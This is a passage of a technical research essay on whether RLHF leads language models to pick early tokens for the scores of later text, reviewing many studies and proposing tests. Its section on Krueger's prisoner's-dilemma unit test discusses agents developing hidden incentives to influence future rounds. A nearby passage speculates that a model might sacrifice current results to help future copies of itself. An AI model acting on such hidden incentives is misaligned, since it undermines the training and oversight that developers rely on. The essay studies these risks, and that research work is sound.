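With the KL weight of 1 and the 2-point cost of abusive text from the earlier estimate, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the size of the effect:

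| How often the reference model repeats the chosen option | Predicted log-odds for the harmless option | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 52:48 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 64:36 |
| 90% | 1.51 | 82:18 |

Association alone would give the same lean in every row. The plan had only two types of prompt, but a researcher could write prompts with many repetition rates and check whether the lean follows this curve. A model would be less likely to pass that test by accident.

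This experiment keeps the controls from the first, including neutral first tokens. Presenting the options in every order must now also cancel any preference for "heads" over "tails", as well as any preference for a letter. Matched pairs show whether the coin-toss wording shifts answers for reasons unrelated to abuse. When both options are equally abusive, the model will write abuse whichever it picks, so later scores give it no reason to favor either one.

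The two prompts still differ in more than repetition, because the candidate tokens are letters in one and the sides of a coin in the other. A better test would keep the original prompt and change only its last instruction, from "reply with the letter" to "reply with the letter and the full text". The candidate tokens and their distance from the abuse would then stay nearly the same.

An equal lean in both prompts wouldn't establish myopia either. If human raters had given the lowest possible score to any answer that picked the abusive option, even by letter alone, writing the option out could not lower the score further. A model that took full account of later scores would then lean equally in both prompts.

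A stronger lean is also ambiguous, because imitation could produce the same pattern. Polite people may be willing to answer "A" even when they wouldn't say the sentence it stands for. Suppose the speakers in a training set pick the abusive option 40% of the time when a letter is enough, and 5% of the time when they have to say the sentence. A perfect next-token predictor would then have log-odds against the abusive option of 0.41 with the letter and 2.94 with the sentence. That difference of 2.5 is larger than the 1.4 between the top and bottom rows of the table.

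Running the same prompts on a model tuned to imitate a polite assistant would show how much of this tendency imitation can produce. A cleaner test is to train a model with an arbitrary score, such as a penalty for mentioning tigers. Ordinary speakers have no reason to avoid mentioning tigers, so imitating them would not produce the tendency.

### Predicting the size of the shift

The formula for the optimum makes a numerical prediction for any pair of tokens, which researchers can estimate by sampling. The test has four steps:

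1. Choose contexts in which the reference model gives substantial probability to two different next tokens.
2. Add each token in turn and let the reference model finish the answer many times.
3. Score the finished answers with the reward model used in training, and average exp(R/b) separately for each token.
4. Compare the logarithm of the ratio of these averages with the actual change in log-odds between the reference model and the trained one.

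In the example with openings A and B, the predicted shift is 1.09. Across many contexts, a model at the optimum would show shifts equal to the predictions, while a model whose choices ignored later scores would show shifts unrelated to the predictions. A partly trained model would probably fall in between. This comparison is a proposal. We found no published study that carries out all of it, though published work supplies most of the parts.

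In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same average to steer a language model without changing its parameters. They present the formula as a known result and emphasise that it is practical because it needs only complete answers from the reference model, not a backward calculation through every possible later token. They also explain why the plain average score is the wrong quantity, and construct simple cases in which two earlier steering methods that relied on it fail to maximise the score or move too far from the reference model.

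The choice of average makes a large difference in the A/B example:

| Quantity compared, divided by b where needed | Apparent shift towards B |
|---|---|
| Average score of the reference model's endings | 1.40 |
| Average score of the optimal model's endings | 0.67 |
| Logarithm of the average of exp(R/b) | 1.09 |

The average score of the reference model's endings understates the value of A, because training would improve those endings. The optimal model's average overstates it, because it leaves out the extra KL penalty for that improvement. A researcher who used either average could wrongly conclude that a perfectly optimised model responds too weakly or too strongly to later scores.

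Sampling adds noise. With 100 endings per token, the standard error of the predicted shift in the A/B example is about 0.12, small enough to distinguish 1.09 from zero. With 10 endings, it is about 0.37. Rare endings cause much larger errors. Suppose one ending in 1,000 scores 2, the rest score 0, and b is 0.2. The true logarithm of the average is 3.1, but a sample of 100 endings will miss the rare one about 90% of the time and give an estimate of 0.

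Researchers already sample on the scale this requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the KL-penalised optimum by reweighting 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the value of a whole prompt from the same kind of average over sampled answers. The first paper's samples could also be used to test opening tokens, though an opening with a probability of 1% would appear in only about 82 of the answers. Testing a token in the middle of an answer requires new samples that start from that point.

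Even if the predicted and measured shifts match, the token's own effect on the score could be the cause. The reward model reads the complete answer, so if it gives higher scores for the word "Certainly" itself, answers that open with "Certainly" will score well even if the rest is no better. To separate the two effects, a researcher could swap the endings written after token A with those written after token B and score the results. If the higher scores move with the endings, the later text is responsible. This test works only when the endings read naturally after both tokens.

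### What published token values show

Estimating a token's value by finishing the answer several times is an established technique. *VinePPO* (2024) uses it to improve PPO, replacing the learned value function with the average score of extra continuations from points within an answer. This is possible because a language model can restart from any piece of text, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can't return to an earlier state.

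The technique takes a lot of computation, since sampling 100 continuations at every position in a 200-token answer means generating 20,000 continuations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for crediting individual steps, also warns that feeding text back into a model may not exactly reproduce the state the model was in when it generated the text. The survey recommends reporting how much the estimate varies between identical repeats. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a small measured shift came from the replay itself.

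The closest published measurement is in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026), which concerns GRPO and similar algorithms. It defines a token's value as the average reward after the model writes that token minus the average reward after the other tokens it might have written.

Comparing the token with unrestricted continuations from the same point would understate this value, because some of those continuations choose the same token. In the A/B example, the average reward is 0.2 after A and 0.41 across all unrestricted answers, a difference of −0.21. But 70% of those answers also open with A, and the difference between A and B is −0.7. *The Cancellation Hypothesis* corrects for this overlap.

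The gap in value between tokens that training made more likely and tokens that it made less likely grew steadily with the number of updates. This is good evidence that training on whole-answer rewards shifts probability towards tokens with higher expected reward. However, value here is the plain average reward under the model's own sampling, so it indicates the direction of the expected shift but not its size at the KL-penalised optimum. A token can also have a high value because it is itself a correct step.

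Estimating each token's value from a ratio of probabilities, without sampling, would take much less compute. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related shortcut in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*. They gave a model a helpful explanation of a problem and then a plausible but wrong one, and measured how the difference changed the probability of each token in an existing answer. Developers have used such ratios to assign credit during training.

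Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the ratios were higher for correct answers. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME problems, the AUC was 0.505, almost exactly the 0.5 expected by chance. In a similar test on biology questions, with Qwen3-8B and the correct answer as the hint, the AUC was between 0.813 and 0.924.

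These ratios come from hints in the prompt, not from RLHF, so the mathematical argument carries over but the percentages don't. Nguyen and colleagues show that ratios give the correct value for small changes in probability only if they equal the tokens' expected outcomes multiplied by one positive constant, plus another constant. A test that checks only whether the ratios rank the tokens correctly would therefore miss some errors. Suppose three tokens have expected outcomes of 0, 1 and 2, and ratios of 0, 1 and 4. The ranking is right, but the step from the middle token to the best one counts three times as much as the step from the worst to the middle, when the two should count equally.

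A large predicted shift may also not appear. Zhou and colleagues used a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write the path to a given goal. Once it has chosen the first step, it only has to follow that path to the end. Models trained by next-token prediction tend to pick the first step at random, so with d paths they are right 1/d of the time.

If the reference model follows whichever path it starts, the correct first step always leads to a score of 1 and every other first step to 0. The formula then predicts a shift of 1/b towards the correct step, which is 10 when b is 0.1. Yet REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, never solved more than 1/d of the test puzzles. *Q♯*, which uses a separate network to supply the values of possible next tokens, solved nearly all of them.

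The puzzle is useful because the right opening token depends on a map that changes each time. A stored preference for one token can't solve it, so the model would have to work out where each path leads. REINFORCE failed, which shows that rewarding the whole answer doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to make such a forecast. RLHF could still teach simpler preferences, which may not require one.

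### Cutting the link during training

Measurements on a finished model can't fully separate the influence of later scores from that of everything else the model has learned. A more direct test is to train two copies of one model in ways that differ only in whether the opening affects the ending. This design is our own proposal and does not come from a published study.

Two copies of a model receive the same prompts and choose between opening tokens A and B. The first copy writes its own ending. For the second, the training software inserts an ending from the first copy's answers to the same prompt, chosen without regard to the opening. The endings must make sense after either opening. The reward model reads only the text after the opening, so the opening itself isn't scored. A policy-gradient update then trains each copy's choice of opening token using the score of the ending that followed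 it.

In the copy with inserted endings, the score is independent of the opening, so the average update is

average of (R − c) × average of ∇ log π(opening) = 0

The second average is zero because the probabilities of the openings add up to 1, so any increase in one comes from a decrease in another. Individual updates will still move the probabilities at random, so the experiment needs several runs with different random seeds.

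By the earlier calculation for frozen endings, with b = 0.5, B should rise from 0.30 to 0.63 in the first copy and stay at 0.30 in the second. Association and imitation can't explain a difference between the copies, because both start from the same parameters and receive the same prompts. If both shift equally, something other than the opening's effect on the ending must be the cause.

The test trains only the opening tokens because updates on the ending tokens would also change the network's shared parameters, which could alter the opening even in the copy with inserted endings. A second round could add those updates to measure their effect. The predicted shift for the first copy would then fall from 1.4 to 1.09.

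The proposed experiment applies the contrast from Caspar Oesterheld's toy model, under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, to a scored answer. Its main weakness is that it tests a training procedure under controlled conditions, so a positive result would show that RLHF can produce non-myopic choices, but not how often a particular chat assistant makes them.

### A game against one's previous move

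Krueger and colleagues designed a test for the opposite problem, in which a system looks ahead even though its training is supposed to prevent it. Their "unit test" for hidden incentives has an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
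|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor γ, cooperating increases the total discounted reward if γ is greater than 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so each move should get credit only for its immediate reward. An agent failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

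Agents trained with ordinary REINFORCE almost always passed. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs a group of agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Failures were more common in large populations and when replacements were more frequent.

Selecting over several rounds can reward cooperation directly, but some agents failed the test even when selection followed every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

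They tested this explanation with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often in the previous round, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that keeps defecting mostly gets −0.5, while one that keeps cooperating mostly gets 0. The two estimates can therefore end up almost equal, even though defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round.

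With γ at 0, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time when the researchers first gave each agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set the previous move to "cooperate". Without that start, every agent learned to defect. The result shows that non-myopic behaviour can arise without any forecast, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in normal training. *Scheming AIs* (2023) takes it as a reason to examine a training process in detail before assuming that it gives no incentive to influence later episodes.

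Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented these failures by rotating agents through separate copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another agent. All the Q-learning agents then defected most of the time. Inserting endings regardless of the opening, as in the proposed training comparison, removes the same link between a choice and its later reward.

The game has to be interpreted differently for RLHF, which deliberately credits early tokens with later results. Suppose a language model writes ten moves as one answer and receives one score for their total. Cooperating adds a net 0.5 on each of the first nine moves but loses 0.5 on the last, so the best answer is to cooperate nine times and then defect. A model that had only learned to favour the word "cooperate" would also cooperate on the last move, so the final choice would help to distinguish a general habit from sensitivity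 to what follows.

### Applying the game to language models

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger proposes trying the game on pretrained language models but gives no experimental results. The main difficulty is how to tell the model what to aim for, since the game was built to compare learning algorithms, not finished models.

One option is to describe the game in a prompt. Krueger expected failures to be hard to interpret and to depend heavily on the wording, and recent work supports this. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models the same record of earlier rounds in seven games. One prompt described the current round as the last, and the other gave a 99% chance of another round. Switching from the first prompt to the second raised or lowered cooperation depending on the game and the model version. The second prompt also told models that their actions would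 be visible and that they should maximise long-run points, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a future round.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) uses a related design to measure how many preferred tasks a model will give up to change the tasks another model receives. In two of its conditions, the descriptions of the other model are identical except that it is called a "continuation" in one and a "fork" in the other. Any difference in the first model's choices would have to come from that word. A similar pair of prompts would be a useful control in Krueger's game.

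Krueger preferred to train the model in the game with γ set to 0. The model would then learn the goal from the reward, and the prompt would need no story about cooperation. He said he would regard cooperation after such training as "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign" and would treat the model with extreme caution. The Q-learning result makes that conclusion less certain, because correlations in the training data produced cooperation in agents far too simple to have hidden aims. Rotating the model through separate copies of the game would help rule out this cause.

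*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes another way a model with a myopic objective might fail. A model could learn functional decision theory, which encourages agents to cooperate with others that reason similarly. It might then accept a worse result on the current example to help future copies of itself. This is speculation about what models could learn.

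A more ordinary explanation is imitation: the model may be continuing the game as a cooperative character would. One participant in the discussion suggested looking for a behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts, which would be harder to attribute to one character. But training can also give a model a consistent character, so breadth alone wouldn't rule out imitation. Comparing the model before and after training on the game, with meaningless symbols for the moves, would leave the model less to imitate.

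### The designs compared

| Design | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or full repetition | Association with nearby abuse as the whole cause | Imitation of a polite speaker |
| Predicted shift from sampled endings | A preference unrelated to the score | The token's own score, unless endings are swapped; imitation of high-scoring answers |
| Path puzzle with new maps | A stored preference for one token | Whether the model forecasts scores in ordinary answers |
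| Own endings or inserted endings | Association, imitation and the token's own score | How much a deployed model does the same; habit or forecast |
| Game described in a prompt | Very little | Wording and simulated characters |
| Game learned with γ = 0 | Direct credit for later rewards | Correlations in training; imitation |

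## How RLHF changes the text models produce

RLHF-trained models give most of their probability to far fewer continuations than base models do. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, much of the improvement depends on a small share of tokens. Both output patterns are consistent with non-myopic choice, but they could also result from supervised tuning on uniform examples, a reward that favours one style of answer, or the mechanics of training on uncertain predictions.

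### Worse at predicting other people's text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of two families of open base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with that of versions trained with RLHF. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 tokens.

The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news, instruction data and three sets of chats. Their perplexity remained higher even after both kinds of model were trained further on each collection.

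Higher perplexity on Wikipedia is expected, because RLHF moves a model towards a different body of text. Higher perplexity on chats is less expected, since those conversations resemble the material used in RLHF. But a collection of chats contains messages from many people, and RLHF favours only the answers that score highest.

The RLHF models also ranked tokens less accurately, so overconfidence was not their only problem. In one test, models had to guess the last word of a story passage. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model ranked an average of 7.6 wrong guesses above the right one, compared with 10.0 for its RLHF version. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the averages were 6.2 and 8.6.

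When the RLHF models continued their own text, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7, whether they were continuing their own text or someone else's. But on human-written text, the RLHF models gave non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

Li and colleagues propose that RLHF models keep to text whose continuation they can predict, because writing a long, coherent answer requires it. If this is right, the models choose early tokens partly for how predictable they make later ones. The researchers looked for signs of this form of looking ahead in repeated samples.

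### Anchor spans

The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. Because RLHF models usually give less varied answers, they adjusted the sampling to compensate. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value p. With p at 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the RLHF models, the two produced similar proportions of distinct short strings. Among four-token strings, 49% were distinct for the 70-billion-parameter base model and 44% for its RLHF version. For the smaller models, the figures were 40% for the base model and 45% for the RLHF version.

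Long strings still recurred much more often in the RLHF answers. On average, the most common ten-token string for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the RLHF answers, almost twice the share for the base models. A quarter of the RLHF answers to a prompt shared a 25-token string, about the length of a sentence.

To see where the repetition occurred, the researchers lined up the 100 answers to each prompt with MAFFT, a program that biologists use to align DNA and protein sequences. They defined an anchor span as a string of at least 30 characters that occupies the same aligned position in at least 20% of the answers. When the prompt asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the RLHF answers contained several anchor spans in the same order, with varying text in between. The base model's answers had no such structure. The RLHF answers overlapped most near the beginning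 and the end.

Li and colleagues call this structure an implicit blueprint. The term suggests that a model chooses later spans in advance and writes towards them, but repeated samples can't establish that. The same structure would appear if each span were simply a likely continuation of the text before it. For example, a model that has just finished a numbered point about syntax will probably write a second numbered point, and it can do so without having planned that point at the start.

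### Does RLHF reward predictable text?

Part of the case for blueprints comes from reinforcement learning theory. An agent that fully controls what happens next can do at least as well as one whose actions have partly random results. A base model writing a long answer risks making an error at every token and then building on it. With a 1% risk per token, only 13% of 200-token answers would contain no error. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF, which starts from such a model, settles on spans that have scored well before because exploring is riskier.

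The argument is incomplete because a language model's only randomness comes from sampling its own tokens, and training can reduce that randomness directly by making bad late tokens less probable. The model does not need to choose early tokens that make the late ones predictable.

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives no bonus for predictability either. Suppose two openings are equally likely before RLHF. One always leads to the same ending, and the other can lead to any of ten endings. If every ending scores the same, the two openings are still equally likely at the optimum.

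The optimum can favour an opening whose eventual score is less predictable. Suppose two openings are equally likely before training. Every ending after the first scores 0.5, while endings after the second score 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both openings average 0.5, but with a KL weight of 0.5, the probability of the second rises from 0.5 to 0.61. This is because training can make the second opening's high-scoring endings more common, while the first opening's endings all score the same.

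Actual training stops short of the optimum, so the proposal could still be right about real models. But a reward that favours particular content would create anchor spans even without a preference for predictable text. If a sentence appears in 5% of the reference model's answers and adds 2 points to the score, it would appear in 74% of answers at the optimum with the same KL weight, and in a sample of 100 answers it would look like part of a blueprint.

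### Fewer plausible continuations

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the narrowing at each step with the branching factor, the exponential of a model's average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

The main comparison covered models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 50 sampled answers per prompt and tasks ranging from exam questions to stories. Tuning for chat typically divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer the reduction could be much larger, from 12 to 1.2, which means that usually only one next token was plausible.

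The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, in base models as well as tuned ones. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again in both kinds of model. Growing confidence during an answer is therefore not a sign of RLHF, although tuning does change how low the branching factor starts and how quickly it falls.

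In another experiment, a base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, a smaller tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a single word. The branching factor dropped, and most of the supplied words came early. Yang and colleagues infer that tuning steers a model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead to text that is already predictable under the base model.

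This experiment is better evidence than the anchor spans because the researchers changed early tokens and observed what followed. It shows that a few words can narrow the rest of an answer, but not that training led the model to use those words for that reason. Example answers used in supervised tuning may also begin with "Sure", and a model that imitates them would learn to do the same without being scored on what came next.

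A further test is less convincing. The researchers cut off answers from a reasoning model at the 25th or 200th token and had the model write new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they interpret as evidence that the model commits to a path. But if the cut answers are ordinary samples and the settings stay the same, the new endings come from the same distribution as the old ones, so average accuracy should not change. The drop probably reflects a difference in how the test selected or sampled the text.

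### Which stage of training causes the narrowing

Every comparison between a base model and a chat model includes the effects of supervised tuning. Yang and colleagues measured the stages separately on a story-writing task, using a publicly released set of models. Supervised tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Adding either DPO or PPO reduced it to 2.17, so supervised tuning accounted for about 90% of the total drop.

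In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised tuning.

A newer study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The Think models write out their reasoning, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

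| Models | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

On average, reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity, but on one set of school mathematics problems it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The training data seems to have mattered a great deal. The Think models' supervised examples came from only two teacher models. When the developers then trained the model further on examples from more varied sources, it regained a median of 40% of its lost diversity.

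These results make it hard to argue that scoring whole answers caused the narrowing that Li and colleagues found, but they don't rule out RLHF as a cause. The reinforcement learning stage for Think and Instruct used checkable rewards and no KL penalty. DPO, the stage that used preferences, had a considerable effect on Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that answers can vary in wording while hardly differing in meaning. On a creative writing task, the Think model scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from the base model's 0.23, but 0.20 for variety of meaning, down from 0.54. This weakens the control in the anchor-span study, which matched models by their proportions of distinct strings, because the RLHF answers could still have been much less varied in meaning.

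In a second control, Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that the large RLHF model was about as varied as its base model. The base model was still less confident than the RLHF model, even on text made by always taking its own most probable token. But this control again judged variety by distinct strings, so it has the same weakness as the first, and loss of diversity could still explain much of the self-predictability.

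Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the reduction remained on a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. A model that stops giving wrong answers will seem less diverse for a reason unrelated to planning.

### A probe for later tokens

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' hidden states, their internal numbers, contained information about later tokens. They trained a linear probe, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of those numbers, on data from 100,000 tokens in each of two datasets. The probe used the numbers from layer 28 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to predict tokens one, two or three places beyond the next one.

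Probes predicted later tokens more accurately from the RLHF model's hidden states than from the base model's, with each model tested on its own text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF model's text is more predictable. If a model often writes the same stock sentence, a probe can guess the end from the beginning, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that the hidden states contain more of a plan.

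The researchers then had each model process the other's text. The base model was better at predicting the RLHF model's later tokens than the RLHF model was at predicting the base model's. They take this as a sign that the RLHF model retains only part of the base model's knowledge. The result also counts against the idea that RLHF adds new foresight, because the base model can evidently predict RLHF text quite well without RLHF training.

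The two models' texts differ in difficulty, so a fairer test of added foresight compares both models' hidden states on the same text. Even then, higher probe accuracy would be evidence only of anticipation or pre-caching, because a probe for later tokens does not measure whether their score affected the choice of an earlier one. Other probing studies have the same limit.

### Where in an answer the changes fall

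If RLHF trains models to choose tokens based on how later tokens will be scored, token probabilities should shift most where the possible continuations differ in score. Finding large shifts mainly between tokens that lead to equally good endings could therefore count against non-myopic choice. Finding the predicted pattern would not establish what caused it.

Changes near the start of an answer are not, by themselves, the predicted pattern. In the earlier example with openings A and B, with b at 0.5, the optimum's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.39, of which the opening contributes 0.14 and the ending 0.24. The ending changes more, even though the shift at the opening comes entirely from later scores.

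Preference training changes a model's token probabilities most at the start of an answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3 model that had gone through repeated rounds of DPO with the same model after supervised tuning alone. For 1,000 instructions, it estimated the KL divergence between the two models at each position from 1,000 sampled tokens. The divergence was high for the first tokens and fell substantially over the answer. Because both models had the same supervised tuning, this comparison isolates the effect of preference training better than a comparison with a base model would.

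Much of the benefit also came from the early changes. The researchers let the DPO model write the first part of an answer and the supervised model write the rest. For a given divergence, this earned more reward than blending the two models' probabilities throughout. The reward covered the whole answer, though, so the gain could come from the opening itself as well as from its influence on the rest.

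Qi and colleagues think the changes come early because the difference between good and bad answers is visible early. To test this, they trained reward models on only the opening portion of every answer in three preference datasets. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark.

| Preference data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
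| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |

Training on half of each answer matched or nearly matched training on full answers overall, but the effect varied by task. With Skywork data, halving the answers reduced accuracy on ordinary chat from 81% to 73% and raised it on reasoning from 70% to 78%. With DPO, training on half-length answers raised a model's length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 25.2%, about as much as training on full ones, but training on a quarter of each answer gave no improvement.

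This finding allows a simpler explanation of early changes. In one of the study's examples, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and the first sentence of each answer is already right or wrong. A model can learn to favour the correct sentence without taking later text into account. But half an answer may contain a hundred tokens or more, and the first token could still be rewarded because of the tokens that follow it in that half.

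*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers another explanation for the early changes. Once the first few tokens of a refusal are in place, the rest follows almost automatically. The paper argues that the gradient at those later positions is therefore small, so training mostly affects the early tokens. This would happen even if the early tokens had no special value for the score.

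Measuring the change by KL divergence also exaggerates the pattern. Suppose training shifts the log-odds between two tokens by 1. If the favoured token started at 50%, it rises to 73%, but if it started at 99%, it rises only to 99.6%. The same shift produces a KL divergence about 40 times as large in the first case. Models tend to be least certain at the start of an answer, so the KL curve would start high and then fall even if training shifted log-odds equally at every position. Comparing log-odds at positions of similar uncertainty would remove this effect.

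### Forking tokens

A model can be uncertain about the next token later in a response, not only at the start. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this uncertainty, as entropy, in more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain what to write. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, slightly less than the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

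The positions where the model was most uncertain often held words that begin a new line of reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" or "since". Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens. Making the model's choices less random at these positions lowered accuracy much more than doing so elsewhere.

They then trained three Qwen3 base models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They trained each model twice, once using every token and once using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives accuracy on two years of the AIME competition.

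| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain did not hurt performance, and it helped the larger models considerably. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse. Reinforcement learning also changed few of the positions where the model was most uncertain. After 1,360 steps, 86.7% of the 14-billion-parameter model's most uncertain positions were also among the base model's, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

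If early choices get credit for where they lead, we would expect the training signal to work through forks. But entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, not how much the choice matters. Two synonyms, for example, can be equally likely and lead to the same answer. The policy gradient is also weak at confident positions for a purely mathematical reason. When a model samples a token with a probability of 0.99, the update to that token's logit is proportional to 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Leaving out the most confident 80% of tokens therefore discards much less than 80% of the training signal.

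The experiment has other limits. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update at a fork also changes predictions elsewhere. With Llama-3.1-8B, training on the top 20% of tokens again did better than training on all of them, but Wang and colleagues consider that result less convincing because both versions scored poorly.

### Swapping the tokens that changed

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, measures the changes directly by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. One version used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that keeps the model close to its starting point. The other used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger changes.

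At each position, the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised tuning changed far more positions. In all three cases, the average divergence was higher near the beginning of an answer, so larger early changes are not unique to reinforcement learning. Large changes also appeared sporadically throughout individual answers.

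The team then swapped tokens between the models wherever they disagreed strongly. In the forward direction, the base model wrote the answer and the trained model supplied the tokens at those points. In the reverse direction, the models switched roles. The table gives results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
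|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The forward results agree with the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which changing about 4% of tokens recovered most of the gain from training. The reverse results show that a small number of the base model's choices can undo the gain, even when the trained model writes everything else. Swapping only the first few tokens had a measurable effect.

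Most of the base model's substitutes were reasonable in context, and many meant much the same as the tokens they replaced. This fits non-myopic choice well, since a token that is no better in itself can still lead to a better solution. Training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with large changes, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

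### Human preferences and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is in one respect a cleaner test of non-myopic choice than RLHF, because the score usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. A word such as "suppose" does not directly raise the score, so if training systematically makes it more likely, the most natural explanation is that better solutions tend to follow it. In RLHF, the word itself may also raise the score.

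The reasoning results support only limited conclusions about chat models, because one wrong step can ruin a mathematical answer, while a friendly or well-organised reply can usually take many acceptable forms. If a preference score depends mainly on tone, training may change tokens throughout the answer rather than mainly at a few points where the answer could go different ways.

The difference between scored tokens is sharper in models that act in an environment. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning and then issue a short command, such as moving a box in the puzzle game Sokoban. For a 3-billion-parameter model, commands made up only about 4% of the tokens. The researchers used a frozen copy of the model to calculate an "energy" for each token, which they treated as a measure of uncertainty. The average energy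 of the commands correlated with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle (0.537, where 1 is a perfect correlation), while the correlation for the reasoning was close to zero.

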